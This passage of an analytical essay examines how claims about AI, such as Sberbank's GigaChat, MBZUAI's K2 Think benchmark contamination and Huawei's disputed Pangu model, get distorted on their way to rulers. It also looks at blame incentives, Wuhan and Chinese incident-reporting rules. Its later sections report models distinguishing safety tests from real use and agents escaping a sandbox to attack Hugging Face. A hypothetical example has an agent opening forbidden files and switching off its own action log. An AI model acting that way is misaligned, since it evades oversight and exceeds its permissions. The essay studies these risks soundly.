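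If AI was still earning Sberbank three times what it cost, the bank should have had more money for satellites. Perhaps returns had fallen, or Gref was joking. But he called AI a triumph when showing Putin what Sberbank could do and a burden when Putin suggested a new expense, and both descriptions helped the bank.

Putin also sees products demonstrated. According to the Kremlin's *AI Journey international conference* (2024), Gref accompanied him round an exhibition in December 2024 that included a smart ring, which uses Sberbank's language model, GigaChat, to interpret data from the wearer's body. The following year, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Putin links nuclear buildout to Russia's AI ambitions*, he saw a humanoid robot from Sberbank, assistants based on GigaChat, and a model from the internet company Yandex. Such demonstrations are good evidence that a product can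 work but poor evidence of how often it fails or how it compares with foreign products, because the company chooses and rehearses the task and no foreign competitors exhibit alongside it.

Gref has been willing to annoy Putin with bad news. In September 2025 he said publicly that Russian growth was "approaching zero" and that the economy was in "technical stagnation", and Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Sberbank CEO earns rebuke from Putin over recession warning for Russian economy* (2025) reported that Putin rebuked him for it. But he was criticising the central bank's interest rates, which he wanted lowered, not a product of his own. That November, according to The Peninsula, a Qatari newspaper, he and Putin publicly discussed the worry of how to motivate people to think when AI can answer any question. That worry is reasonable, but it concerns how the public uses AI and needn't lead to awkward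 questions about GigaChat.

### Which models are Russian?

Sberbank has also claimed that Russia is one of seven countries with their own national language model. Its first deputy chief executive, Alexander Vedyakhin, told Reuters in November 2025 that these countries were emerging as a new "nuclear club". In mid-2026, Putin said that Russia was one of only three countries able to develop home-grown models that can be used in sensitive areas such as government and defence, according to a news report carried by the stock exchange operator Euronext.

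The claimed group of countries seems to have shrunk by four in about half a year. Putin may have been using a stricter test, since he was speaking of models fit for sensitive work. But the French company Mistral trains its own models, and it's difficult to find a definition that includes Russia, China and the United States but excludes France. The smaller number makes Russia look better, whoever supplied it.

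A language model can be "home-grown" in several senses. A model consists of a design and a very large set of numbers, called weights, which it acquires in training. A Russian team can invent the design and train the model from random starting weights. It can borrow a published foreign design and still do all the training itself. Or it can take a foreign model, train it a little longer on Russian text, and relabel it. A minister who types in a question may not be able to tell the results apart, but the last method takes a small fraction of the computing power and expertise, and it leaves the country dependent on whoever releases the next foreign model.

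Russians in the industry disagree about which of their models deserve the label. Vedyakhin said that Russia needed at least two or three original models for public services, health care and education, and that "retrained foreign models" wouldn't do. He argued this partly on security grounds, since officials can't upload confidential information to a foreign service. That concern is weaker when a Russian company downloads a foreign model and runs it on its own computers. A rule against retrained models would also exclude some of Sberbank's competitors from government contracts, so Vedyakhin was not neutral.

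Sberbank has evidence for its claim. *GigaChat Family* (2025), a paper published by the Association for Computational Linguistics, describes the models' design and their training from the first stage, and compares them with multilingual models on Russian and English tests. Sberbank also released three of the models, which outsiders can examine. It offered its best models only through an online service, where people can ask them questions but can't inspect the weights. Outsiders would therefore have to rely on Sberbank's account of the origin of the version that Putin sees.

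No one claims that GigaChat runs on purely Russian hardware. Reuters reported that during Putin's visit to China in May 2026, Gref told Russian state television he hoped to run it on Chinese chips. Russian buyers have complained that Chinese chips are unstable and often overheat, according to Colville (2026) in *01.AI and DeepSeek in Kazakhstan*, a China Media Project newsletter. Putin could hardly be unaware of these hardware problems, since sanctions have made the chip shortage part of his own diplomacy.

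### K2 Think and the test questions

The clearest case of outsiders discrediting a state-backed lab's claim comes from Abu Dhabi. The Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence (MBZUAI) is a public university named after the president of the United Arab Emirates. In September 2025, its Institute of Foundation Models released K2 Think, a "reasoning" model, meaning it writes out a long chain of working before it answers.

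Cheng, Fan and colleagues wrote in *K2-Think* that their model matched or surpassed "much larger models such as GPT-OSS 120B and DeepSeek v3.1". K2 Think has 32 billion parameters, or weights, while OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B has about 120 billion and DeepSeek's model has several hundred billion. If the claim held, a small country could equal the leading free models at a fraction of the cost.

The team built K2 Think from Qwen2.5, a free model from Alibaba, and disclosed this. They trained it on worked solutions that another group had collected, and then on nearly 92,000 problems with checkable answers, rewarding it when it got them right. When K2 Think is given a question, a second model drafts a plan, K2 Think produces three answers, and a model outside K2 Think compares them and picks the best.

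To compare K2 Think with its rivals, the team combined four sets of hard mathematics problems into one score by dividing total correct answers by total questions. Two of the sets were the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American school competition with 30 questions a year. Another, Omni-MATH-HARD, had 173 questions, so it counted for almost three times as much as both years of AIME together.

Researchers at ETH Zurich, the Swiss technical university, found that at least 87 of those 173 problems were in K2 Think's training data. This overlap, known as benchmark contamination, affected at least half of the test that mattered most. Nobody knows exactly how much K2 Think gained, but an invented example shows how large the effect can be. If a model can solve 40 per cent of new problems and 90 per cent of those it has practised on, it would score about 65 per cent on a test with 87 practised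 problems and 86 new ones, well above the 40 per cent it would score if all the problems were new.

The Zurich researchers also objected that the lab had compared K2 Think's best of three answers with single attempts by other models. In the lab's own paper, Cheng and colleagues report that an intermediate version of K2 Think solved about 79 per cent of the 2024 AIME problems on one try. The figure rose to about 93 per cent when they gave it up to 128 tries and counted a problem as solved if any try was right. Three tries help less than 128, and K2 Think's system has to choose among its answers without knowing which is right. Still, a fair comparison would have given every model the same three tries and the same judge. It would also have counted the size of the helper model, which the headline figure of 32 billion parameters leaves out.

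The researchers also found that the lab had run rival models at weaker settings. Many reasoning models have a setting for how long they run before answering, and they do better on hard mathematics with more time. Running a rival below its full setting therefore skews the comparison in the lab's favor, just as boosting the lab's own model would.

K2 Think exists and is much better at mathematics than the model it started from, so none of these problems amounts to inventing a result. The training data could have overlapped with the test by accident, because the problems circulate widely and the team had inherited one of its data sets. Cheng and colleagues disclosed the three attempts and the outside judge. The paper, the data and the downloadable model together gave experts everything they needed to see that the comparison was lopsided.

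A busy official would read only the first paragraph, or a summary of it, and come away thinking that MBZUAI had equalled OpenAI and DeepSeek with a far smaller model. Nobody has published what the university told the government of Abu Dhabi, so it is not known whether, or how soon, anyone there heard about the objections.

### What the lab did next

MBZUAI's later releases suggest that it changed its habits, perhaps because of the criticism. In January 2026 it announced a successor with 70 billion parameters. According to MBZUAI's *K2 Think V2* (2026), the team had removed training problems that also appeared in the main tests. They also replaced Alibaba's model with one they had trained themselves, which let them call the result "fully sovereign". If that description is fair, there is a good case for including the Emirates on Putin's list.

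The lab also had Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, run its own tests. On one test of factual knowledge, the rate of made-up answers had fallen from 89 per cent in the underlying model to 52 per cent. That is still very high, and a lab that wanted only good publicity could have left it out. MBZUAI had also narrowed its headline claim, now calling its model the strongest "fully open-source" reasoning model. This claim is easier to defend, and first place is easier to reach, because the category excludes most of the well-known competitors, whose makers don't publish their training data.

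Outside testers checked the model's abilities but not its safety. The state-funded lab ran the safety tests itself and gave the model mostly excellent marks, including 98.2 per cent for refusing to help with violence, crime and similar harms. It also volunteered bad news, publishing a score of 83 per cent on privacy and physical safety and labelling the risk there "critical". The tests it reported covered familiar harms, such as leaked personal data and requests for hacking tools, but not loss of control.

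Then in September 2026 the lab released K2 Horizon and, after an audit, cut its own coding score from 70.2 per cent to 66.9 per cent. The 3.3-point difference is small, and a lab hoping to impress could easily have kept quiet about it. In terms of the earlier inequality, the lab may have learned from its humiliation in 2025 that exposure was more likely than it had thought. But admitting a small error is also an easy way to win back trust, and the lab might have become more careful anyway as it grew. It isn't possible to tell which explanation is right from one lab's history.

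### The Pangu dispute

In July 2025 Huawei was accused of building a model from Alibaba's Qwen, which K2 Think's makers had done openly. Huawei's research division, Noah's Ark Lab, had released a model called Pangu Pro MoE and said it was the first of its kind built entirely on Huawei's Ascend chips. On 4 July an anonymous person or group using the name HonestAGI posted a paper arguing that Huawei had not trained the model from scratch. HonestAGI claimed there was an "extraordinary correlation" between Pangu and Qwen 2.5 14B, according to The Star's *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's*.

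HonestAGI called its method a fingerprint. A language model has many layers, each with numerical parameters for attention, the step that determines which earlier words matter for the next one. The analysis compared how these parameters were distributed in the two models, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The reasoning is that further training a finished model will shift the individual numbers but preserve their overall pattern, while models trained separately should have different patterns.

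A day later Noah's Ark Lab denied it. The lab said that Pangu Pro was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models" and that its design contained important innovations. It acknowledged that some of the code followed common open-source practice and said it had properly licensed and marked every such component. That explains similar code, which is common, but not similar weights. Huawei's answer on the weights was simply that it had trained the model itself.

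Posts then appeared from someone claiming to work on the project. According to Digitimes' *Huawei PanguLM lead exits, reviving model controversy*, they alleged that staff had taken competitors' models and trained them further, and complained about how Huawei managed its research. According to the posts, teams that got quick results by adapting someone else's model were rewarded at the expense of colleagues who were slowly building one from scratch. If so, the competition inside Huawei resembled the contest for state money, with managers in the ministry's role.

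The insider was anonymous, and nobody independent has confirmed the story. It could be true, but an employee who had lost an argument over resources would also have a motive to write it. HonestAGI was anonymous too, and its analysis later disappeared from the code-sharing site GitHub, though an archive kept a copy. In March 2026 Digitimes reported that Wang Yunhe, the head of both the lab and the Pangu project, had left to found a start-up. Many senior AI researchers in China have done the same, so his departure is little evidence for or against the accusation.

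The correlation itself isn't proof either. Its significance depends on how often separately trained models correlate this strongly, especially when they have similar designs and training data. The correlation would be much stronger evidence that Huawei's model started from Qwen if it occurred in one such pair in a thousand than if it occurred in one in ten. The best evidence would be any copies of the model that Huawei saved during training, because a model trained from scratch begins as random numbers and improves gradually, whereas one that started from Qwen would be competent in the earliest copy.

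The accusation is serious because Pangu was supposed to prove that Ascend chips can support a large model from beginning to end. A company could train Qwen a little further on Ascend chips and truthfully say that it had done its training on Chinese hardware, but Alibaba would have done most of the work, and the result would show very little about what the chips can do. Beijing needs to know this when it decides how far China can do without Nvidia, the American company whose chips most AI developers prefer. Months earlier, Ren had reportedly told Xi that worries about domestic chips had eased.

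### Pleading weakness

In January 2026 several leading Chinese researchers said publicly that China was well behind the United States in AI. At a summit on 10 January, Lin Junyang, the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, gave China a 20 per cent chance of overtaking the United States within three to five years, according to Colville. People from Tencent and Zhipu AI, two other big developers of language models, also spoke. Semafor's *Chinese AI leaders warn the US' lead is widening* (2026) reported that the speakers saw only a slim chance of catching up, because Chinese companies had too few resources and American export controls kept them short of chips.

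This admission of weakness looks like the opposite of overstatement, and it came from people whose own models were at issue. But one China technology analyst cited by Semafor thought they were lobbying Beijing to let them buy Nvidia's powerful H200 chips. The government had been pressing companies to use Chinese hardware and was reportedly about to approve the imports. Admitting a weakness can win resources, just as boasting can, if the speaker can name something the ruler could provide to fix it.

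The chip makers have the opposite interest. In December 2025, a month before the summit, Ren played down the chip shortage and predicted a surplus of computing power, according to Caixin Global's *Huawei's Ren Downplays Chip Shortage, Touts AI for Industrial Value* (2025). Huawei sells AI chips and would lose orders if Chinese companies could buy more from Nvidia, while Alibaba wants the best chips for its models, whoever makes them. If Xi had asked both about China's position, he would have received different answers, each serving the interests of the person who gave it.

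Hearing experts disagree is probably better for a ruler than getting one answer, because he can ask what each stands to gain. But it doesn't tell him who is right, and he can't assume the truth lies in between, since one side may be entirely correct. To find out, he needs evidence from outside the dispute, such as the tests that governments run on foreign models.

There are also reasons to think that the researchers meant what they said. They spoke in public, in front of competitors and customers, and Alibaba and Tencent don't gain commercially from telling buyers that American products are better. Their colleagues abroad could compare the models. They also didn't all say the same thing. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Zhipu, hoped that the shortage of chips would force Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, a point that a lobbyist would be unlikely to emphasise. Lin blamed the lack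 of chips but also a risk-averse work culture, which more Nvidia chips would not fix.

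## Why fear of blame keeps warnings from rising

The researchers who publicly admitted that Chinese AI lagged behind had something to ask for, but an engineer who finds a fault in her own lab's system usually doesn't. She has to decide whether to tell her boss about a problem that will delay a launch and may look like her own mistake.

In a hypothetical case, a researcher thinks her lab's system has a 5 per cent chance of causing a serious accident. If it does, there is a 30 per cent chance that investigators will blame her, and the damage to her career would be 100 on an arbitrary scale. The expected damage from keeping quiet is 0.05 × 0.3 × 100, or 1.5. If she warns her boss, there is a 50 per cent chance that he will blame her for the delay. The damage would then be only 10, perhaps a lost bonus and a bad year, but the expected damage is 0.5 × 10, or 5. Silence is safer for her, even though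 being blamed for an accident would do ten times as much damage as being blamed for a delay.

Everyone else would be better off if the engineer spoke up. If the accident would do 10,000 of damage and a warning would prevent it, her silence adds 500 to the country's expected damage. Many engineers would speak up for that reason alone, and the calculation shows only how strong an incentive to stay silent their consciences would have to overcome.

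A ruler who wants to hear from her could threaten a harsher penalty for silence, but he would have to raise it from 100 to more than 333 before silence became the worse choice for her. Better investigators wouldn't be enough, because even if they were certain to find her, her expected penalty for silence would be 5, the same as for a warning. It is easier to reduce the penalty for warning. She would speak if her boss's displeasure counted as anything below 3 instead of 10. At 2, for example, her expected penalty for warning him would drop to 1.

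The problem gets worse where anyone connected with bad news loses everything. She might then also lose 100 if she is blamed for the delay, so her expected loss would be 50 if she warns and still only 1.5 if she stays silent. This is one reason to expect the prosecutions of Russian scientists to make their colleagues quieter.

The engineer also has a reason not to look too closely. If another week of testing might raise her estimate of an accident from 5 to 20 per cent, her expected penalty for silence would be 6 and she would have to speak, so skipping the test is more comfortable. And if she does warn her boss and he goes ahead anyway, 19 times out of 20 nothing will happen and she will look like an alarmist. A boss who judges warnings by what happens next will conclude that he can ignore her.

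A researcher's warning also puts her superior in a difficult position. Until she speaks, he can truthfully say that nobody told him. Afterwards he must either act or answer for not acting, so he may prefer not to hear the warning, or at least not to receive it in writing. The ministry official above him and the ruler's staff face the same choice, so a warning can disappear before it reaches the ruler, just as a poor test result can.

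### Lying, leaving out and waiting

The engineer can lie about a failed test or leave it out of her report, as a lab head can with his scores. She can also put off reporting it while she runs the test again, asks a colleague, and waits until after the minister's visit.

Waiting is tempting because even a careful engineer would wait a little before reporting a problem. A single odd result may be a mistake, and reporting every one would waste time. Someone who waits can still report later, and if an accident happens first, she can say she was checking the result.

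Delay is even harder to punish than selective reporting, because an inspector has to establish when someone knew enough to report, which even an honest witness may not remember. Strict rules against false reporting can therefore push people to wait, which can do as much harm as lying when the danger is an infectious disease or software that copies itself.

### Deaths just under the limit

From 2004, China's central government gave each province "death ceilings", yearly limits on accidental deaths of various kinds. Exceeding a limit hurt provincial officials' chances of promotion. In *The Distortionary Effects of Incentives in Government* (2017), the economists Raymond Fisman and Yongxiang Wang compared the deaths that provinces reported with these limits.

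The method resembles the one used to catch companies relabelling costs as research at a tax threshold. Suppose, for illustration, 60 reports come within a few per cent of their ceilings. Accidents are partly a matter of luck, so about 30 should land just above the ceiling and 30 just below. If 50 land below and 10 above, officials have probably moved about 20 from above to below. Fisman and Wang found a sharp drop of this kind just above the ceiling for every category of accident.

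Some of the clustering could be innocent. An official close to his limit in November might shut dangerous mines until the new year, which would save lives. But he can't control accidents precisely enough to stop at 99 deaths instead of 101, so a sharp break points to someone altering the count.

The programme may still have made people safer. Reported deaths fell more in provinces that also gave city officials safety incentives, which Fisman and Wang interpret as incentives at different levels of government reinforcing each other. But those incentives also gave city officials a reason to hide deaths, so the real decline may have been smaller. Fisman told the American Economic Association that anyone who sets such incentives should expect inspectors both to make things safer and to manipulate the measure.

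Changing 102 deaths to 99 misleads Beijing very little, since a planner would make much the same decisions with either number. The damage is greater when the event is rare. If a lab has had one alarming incident all year, an official who leaves it out reports a year with no incidents.

### Wuhan and the system built to prevent it

The best-documented failure of a warning in recent Chinese history happened inside a system that the government had built to stop officials from hiding bad news. Local governments had concealed cases during the SARS epidemic of 2002–03. From January 2004, hospitals could enter cases in an online database that the health authorities in Beijing could read. Reports had previously gone up once a month, one level at a time, according to *Centralization vs. Decentralization in COVID-19 Responses* (Lv, Luo and Duckett, 2021). The average time to report a diagnosed case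 fell from five days to four hours, according to The Regulatory Review.

Officials described China's disease-reporting system as immune from meddling, the NZ Herald reported. A former deputy director of China's Center for Disease Control and Prevention said in the South China Morning Post's *Coronavirus* that the system cost 730 million yuan and had worked well for avian flu and plague. She was surprised to learn that nobody had used it in December 2019, when patients with an unknown pneumonia began to fill Wuhan's hospitals.

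Lv and colleagues show how officials got round China's national database for reporting cases. Doctors couldn't enter cases themselves, so a designated office in each hospital did it, and The Regulatory Review adds that the head of the hospital had to approve. The national CDC ran the database but couldn't make hospitals use it. National standards called for hospitals to report unknown infectious diseases within two hours, but the standards weren't legally binding. A 2007 law had also put local governments in charge of all but the most serious health emergencies. City health officials therefore had to obey the local leaders who controlled their careers, while the health authorities above them could only give advice.

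Late that December, Wuhan's doctors did report cases to their hospitals, which telephoned the local CDC instead of using the database. On 30 December the city's health commission told hospitals to email it their cases by 4 p.m. that day. George Gao, the head of the national CDC, learned of the outbreak the same day from social media, according to Dali Yang's *Will China Respond to the Next Novel Infectious Disease Better?* (2026). By early January a hospital needed permission from the city and then the province to enter a confirmed case. Doctors at Wuhan Central Hospital later said that an instruction to report cautiously had turned into "trying not to report at all".

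The city reported no new confirmed cases from 5 to 17 January. Its annual political meetings ran from 6 to 10 January, and the province's from 11 to 17 January. Lv and colleagues argue that local leaders' promotions depended mainly on social stability and economic growth, so they were very reluctant to announce an outbreak during the meetings. The dates fit this explanation well but don't prove it.

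Wuhan's officials may not have needed to lie to report zero new cases. They counted only patients who had been exposed to a particular seafood market, a condition that the national experts had not set. This rule excluded patients with no link to the market, who were the best evidence that people were catching the virus from each other.

Evidence that the virus was contagious was available early. On 30 December a team from the provincial and city CDCs noted that several members of one family had fallen ill, according to Good Authority, a political science website. Three weeks passed before a new national team concluded that the virus was highly contagious. In the meantime the authorities investigated or punished doctors who had passed on warnings, and others in Wuhan who were deciding whether to speak up could see what had happened to those doctors.

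Even after the outbreak became public, officials chose their words carefully. The deputy head of the national CDC said the system was "not activated that expeditiously", according to The China Project's *Cover-ups and mess-ups in Wuhan* (2020).

Fear of blame doesn't explain everything, though. Dali Yang, a University of Chicago political scientist who has written a book on the outbreak, stresses that officials and experts had plenty of data but misread it because they were too attached to the idea that people were catching the virus from animals at the market. Swaine (2020), in *Chinese Crisis Decision Making*, found that the central government mostly followed its own emergency procedures and that this eventually worked well. He treats the early reporting as a major exception and faults both central and local authorities for it. A reassuring report can come from a scientist with a wrong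 theory or from an official protecting a career, and leaders in Beijing would have difficulty telling which.

Bad news about disease control had also reached national leaders before the outbreak. In 2018, China's national legislature inspected eight provinces and regions and reported that local disease control was weak, funding was unstable and departments coordinated badly. This criticism applied to the whole country, so no mayor had to answer for it alone. A report in December 2019 that Wuhan had a contagious new disease, however, would have exposed particular officials to blame.

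Chinese health officials had rehearsed for something like Covid. They held a national exercise in July 2019, and the province around Wuhan ran its own drills before it hosted an international military sports event. Dali Yang notes that the scenarios involved an imported disease. Reporting a problem that came from abroad is easier to rehearse because nobody at home is to blame for it.

### Whether China forgets its disasters

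In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Bill Drexel and Hannah Kelley, then at the think tank CNAS, used this history to argue that a serious AI accident is most likely in China. The article opens with Chernobyl. They argue that an accident in the United States brings news coverage, public anger and new safety rules, while in China censors suppress the news, so citizens can't demand changes and the government doesn't have to learn. They call this "disaster amnesia".

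They cite the 2011 collision of two high-speed trains near Wenzhou, after which the authorities buried wreckage. They also describe how at least a million people caught HIV in the 1990s by selling blood or receiving contaminated transfusions, while local officials suppressed early reports. Many of those officials were later promoted.

They think the result is a country too optimistic about technology. In a 2022 Ipsos survey, nearly four in five Chinese respondents thought AI's benefits outweighed its risks, compared with 35 per cent of Americans. Drexel and Kelley expect that this optimism, a government rushing to lead the world in AI, and officials who hide early signs of trouble will together let a small accident grow into a disaster.

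The survey is weak evidence for amnesia. Drexel and Kelley themselves note that the Chinese associate technology with their escape from poverty, which could explain the optimism without censorship. The survey also polled the public, whereas engineers and officials decide whether to release a model. They can read about accidents abroad, which Chinese censors have little reason to hide, including those that Western labs have disclosed about their own models.

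A government can also hide a disaster from the public without hiding it from the ruler. Drexel and Kelley accuse the government of refusing to acknowledge mass radiation poisoning from its nuclear tests, but the leaders who ordered the tests knew they had taken place. Without a free press, a ruler loses a source of information, but he may still know far more than he admits.

The government has responded to past disasters. SARS led to the disease database, accidental deaths led to the ceilings, and Covid led to new laws. According to Lv and colleagues, the reforms after SARS failed because they left officials' career incentives unchanged. This explanation is narrower than the claim that the government simply forgot, and the evidence for it is better.

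Fear of blame should affect AI labs as it does hospitals, because engineers and health officials both have bosses and careers. But a lab could hide bad news for longer than Wuhan did, because an outbreak eventually becomes visible to outsiders. Thailand and Japan found infected travellers in mid-January 2020, and these cases helped Chinese officials understand what they were dealing with. When a model behaves alarmingly in a test, the only evidence may be a log file that belongs to the lab.

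However, much of Wuhan's trouble came from the mayor's power over the city's hospitals. A leading AI lab in Beijing may deal directly with national ministries, so its warnings would pass through fewer offices. If it publishes its model, researchers elsewhere can look for faults themselves. There is no publicly documented case of a Chinese AI lab hiding a dangerous test result from the government, so Drexel and Kelley's argument about AI rests on parallels from other fields.

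Another part of Drexel and Kelley's case is weaker now. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Kelley told Joe Webster that relatively few people in China were speaking out about the dangers of AI and that whistleblowers there had essentially no protection. But Sheehan (2024), in *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, found that Beijing had made AI safety a higher priority, though it still tied the subject to competition with other countries.

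Some of the people raising concerns are well connected. *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) describes a September 2024 statement in which an international group of experts asked governments to prepare for AI emergencies. The signatories included Andrew Yao, China's only winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the Chinese cabinet. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), both men also belong to a network of Chinese AI institutions that represents the country abroad and advises the government. The newsletter issue *China bans AI partners for minors and lays out AI agent threats* reports that in 2026 a major Chinese standards body published a 90-page report on 11 threats from AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks on their own.

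All of these people warned about AI in general. A professor who tells the cabinet that AI agents could be dangerous risks little and may gain influence. That is very different from an engineer reporting that the agent her lab demonstrated to the cabinet last week ignored its instructions in testing. The first kind of warning is clearly reaching Beijing, but we can't infer much from that about whether the second kind is. Similarly, in health, the legislature heard that disease control was weak, but nobody at the national CDC got a timely report from Wuhan.

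### Rules against concealment

When the Wuhan outbreak began, China's infectious disease law already penalized concealing, falsifying or delaying reports. Those penalties applied to the reports themselves, but Lv and colleagues found no equivalent penalty for failing to use the national database. A hospital could phone the local office and comply with the letter of the rule against concealment without informing Beijing.

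The closest thing to a general reporting duty for AI companies comes from cybersecurity rules that the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, issued in September 2025. The rules took effect on 1 November and cover every network operator in China, including foreign companies, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). An ordinary operator must report an incident to the provincial regulator within four hours, and the province must report the most serious incidents to Beijing within another hour, according to Latham & Watkins' *China's CAC Announces New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures*.

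The law firms disagree about which incidents an operator has to report. Morgan Lewis reads the duty as starting with relatively large incidents, such as a leak of more than a million people's personal information. Latham & Watkins thinks the text covers incidents of any size. The difference matters for near misses, which provide warnings before anyone is hurt.

The regulator created no new penalties. DLA Piper's *China New Stricter and 4 Hour Data Breach Reporting Requirements* (2025) explains that officials apply existing laws, and can punish both the company and the responsible individuals more severely if hiding or delaying a report leads to serious harm. In the invented example, this raises the penalty of 100. But she would face the higher penalty only if the accident happened and someone blamed her, so she still multiplies it by the 5 per cent chance of an accident and the 30 per cent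 chance of blame. If the penalty tripled to 300, her expected loss from staying silent would be 4.5, still less than the loss of 5 from giving a warning.

Leniency may do more to encourage reporting. Operators that took reasonable precautions, followed their emergency plans and reported on time may receive a lighter punishment or none, according to Bird & Bird's *New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Measures in China*. This gives the company less to fear from reporting honestly. It helps an engineer less if her boss has already decided to keep quiet, although she could use the regulator's public hotline, which CMS's *China Releases Administrative Measures for the Reporting of National Cybersecurity Incidents* lists along with a website and a fax number.

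The rules also make honesty riskier in one respect. Within thirty days of dealing with an incident, the operator must send the regulator a final report on its causes, the damage and the lessons learned. CMS notes that this report must also cover accountability. A manager who reports an incident therefore knows that he will later have to explain whose fault it was.

TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, published a separate guide to emergency procedures for generative AI services on 22 September 2025. It sorts incidents into ten categories, including content security breaches, data leaks and cyberattacks, according to MLex's *China issues emergency-response guidelines for AI-service security incidents* (2025). The draft had four levels of severity, based on the effect on business operations and data, financial loss and harm to society, according to Digital Policy Alert's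 *Opened consultation on TC260 guide to generated artificial intelligence service security*.

If a model deceived its testers inside a lab and nobody lost money or data, the incident would rank low on every one of those scales. Yet it might be the most important thing the ruler could learn about the technology that year. Trivium China's *TC260 releases genAI content control standard* (2025) says the guide addresses several kinds of risk but, as the title suggests, treats it mainly as a tool for controlling what chatbots write. Similarly, Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*, a legal handbook, says providers must stop generating illegal content at once and correct the fault, for instance by retraining the model.

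Amendments that took effect in January 2026 added the first mention of AI to China's Cybersecurity Law, but The Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* explains that the new article sets no detailed obligations. The legislature has a general AI law on its work plan but has not published a draft.

Health officials have gone further. The legislature revised the infectious disease law in April 2025 and passed a new law on health emergencies that September. Together, they prohibit interference with reporting and protect people who report. In February 2026 the national disease control administration announced rewards for whoever first reports a major outbreak, and it now also monitors other signals, such as online medicine sales. The protections and rewards make it easier to give a warning, and the extra signals make it more likely that someone will notice an unreported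 outbreak. AI regulators could copy all of this except perhaps the monitoring of medicine sales, which has no obvious equivalent in a lab.

Dali Yang expects these reforms to help but doubts that they remove the danger in the first days of an outbreak, when a local official has a career to protect and can't yet be sure he is right. An AI engineer may stay in that position much longer, because no wave of patients will show whether the engineer is right.

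It is also unclear how regulators use the new rules. No public record seems to show a Chinese regulator punishing an AI lab for concealing a dangerous result or rewarding one for reporting it. Even a published count of incidents would be hard to interpret, because a lab with no faults and a lab whose engineers are afraid to mention them would both report zero. To tell them apart, an official would have to send someone to inspect the logs.

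## Why abstract AI dangers are hard to explain to a ruler

An inspector who finds something alarming in the logs still has to explain it to the ruler. A ruler who has never trained a model can watch a robot cross a stage and draw his own conclusions, but he can't directly observe a 2 per cent chance that software not yet in use will one day disobey the people running it.

Elected leaders have this difficulty too. Stephen Clare, a lead writer of an international scientific report on AI safety, told China Daily that policymakers had many questions about AI and little agreement on the technical facts. But in a democracy, political rivals and journalists argue about the answers in public, so an elected leader has more chances to notice a misunderstanding.

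### Checking a skill and checking a danger

Here are two invented claims about the same model:

| | "It can find security flaws in software" | "It may disobey its operators in use" |
|---|---|---|
| Who can check | A programmer outside the lab, if the lab lets her try the model | Someone with the lab's logs and enough computing power for thousands of test runs |
| When | The same afternoon | Partly before release, fully only afterwards |
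| What counts as proof | One real flaw | A rate over many runs, plus reasons to think the model will behave in use as it did in tests |

A lab can prove that a model has a skill with a single success, but it cannot prove that a model is safe with any number of uneventful tests. A model that misbehaves 3 per cent of the time will get through 100 runs without misbehaving about one time in 20. As a rule of thumb, after n runs with no failures, a lab can be 95 per cent confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. To show that a model misbehaves less than once in 10,000 runs, a lab would need about 30,000 runs without a failure.

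Even that assumes the model behaves the same way in use as in tests. Fattahi (2026) writes in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a summary of the report that Clare helped write, that models are learning to distinguish safety tests from real use. If so, 30,000 clean runs might show only that the model behaves well in tests.

A ruler can't learn much about which warning to believe by waiting to see what happens. Suppose one adviser puts the chance of a serious accident this year at 5 per cent, another puts it at 1 per cent, and the ruler trusts them equally. If the year passes quietly, he should still think it 49 per cent likely that the more worried adviser was right, because both thought a quiet year very likely. If there is an accident, he should raise that to 83 per cent, but by then it is too late to prevent the accident. And if he took precautions and nothing happened, he can't tell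 whether they worked or were unnecessary.

A claim that a model equals the best American ones is also hard to check, as K2 Think showed. And some dangers are easy to demonstrate because they are skills. Officials who doubt that a model can break into computers can ask to see it do so. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes how the hacking ability of Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic, led the White House to set up what amounts to compulsory approval for the most advanced models.

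A ruler can't ask to see a model disobey, because a demonstration arranged by the lab would prove only that someone could set one up. This may be why loss of control gets less of a hearing than misuse, since governments already have police and ministries to deal with people who do harm on purpose. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) describes conversations around the World AI Conference in Shanghai that July. Graylin concluded that proposals about loss of control were unlikely to get far with Chinese regulators, while proposals to stop criminals and other bad actors from using AI for cyberattacks or biological and chemical weapons had a better chance.

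Loss of control became a little less abstract that same month, when agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. An official in Beijing can now cite a specific incident, and can do so safely because the lab was American.

### One finding in four memos

Imagine that a lab is testing an AI agent to handle paperwork for a ministry. The researcher writes to her lab head:

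"In 4 of 100 test runs the model acted outside its instructions. In three it opened files we had told it not to open, and in one it switched off the log of its own actions. The true rate could be from 1 to 10 per cent. Our tasks took minutes, but the ministry's will take hours and the model will have more permissions, so I don't know what the rate will be in use. We should do 1,000 more runs before release."

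The lab head writes to the ministry, "In testing, the model departed from its instructions in about 4 per cent of runs. The team is working on this." He leaves out the range because the official would ask which figure was right, and he couldn't say. He doesn't mention the difference between tests and use because it seems obvious to him. He omits the log partly because it would take a paragraph to explain and partly because it is the detail most likely to stop the project. He writes "working on this" instead of mentioning the 1,000 runs because he hasn't decided whether to pay for them.

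Suppose a ministry official wants one figure from each of five labs. Four report success rates, but the fifth reports that its agent acted outside its instructions in 4 per cent of tests. To match the others, he tells the ruler's office that the agent followed its instructions in 96 per cent of tests. This is correct, but 96 per cent sounds like a very good exam mark. If the rate held in use, an agent given 10,000 tasks a day would act outside its instructions 400 times a day.

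The ruler's staff have one page to cover a dozen subjects. They write, "The new AI system has passed its safety tests with a score above 95 per cent." Nobody had set a pass mark, so "passed" is the first false claim in the chain of reports, though the person who wrote it probably believes it.

Fear of blame gives people another reason to make cuts like these, but four conscientious people who were short of time could have produced the same page without it. The ruler has no reason to ask about the log, since he doesn't know that the model switched it off.

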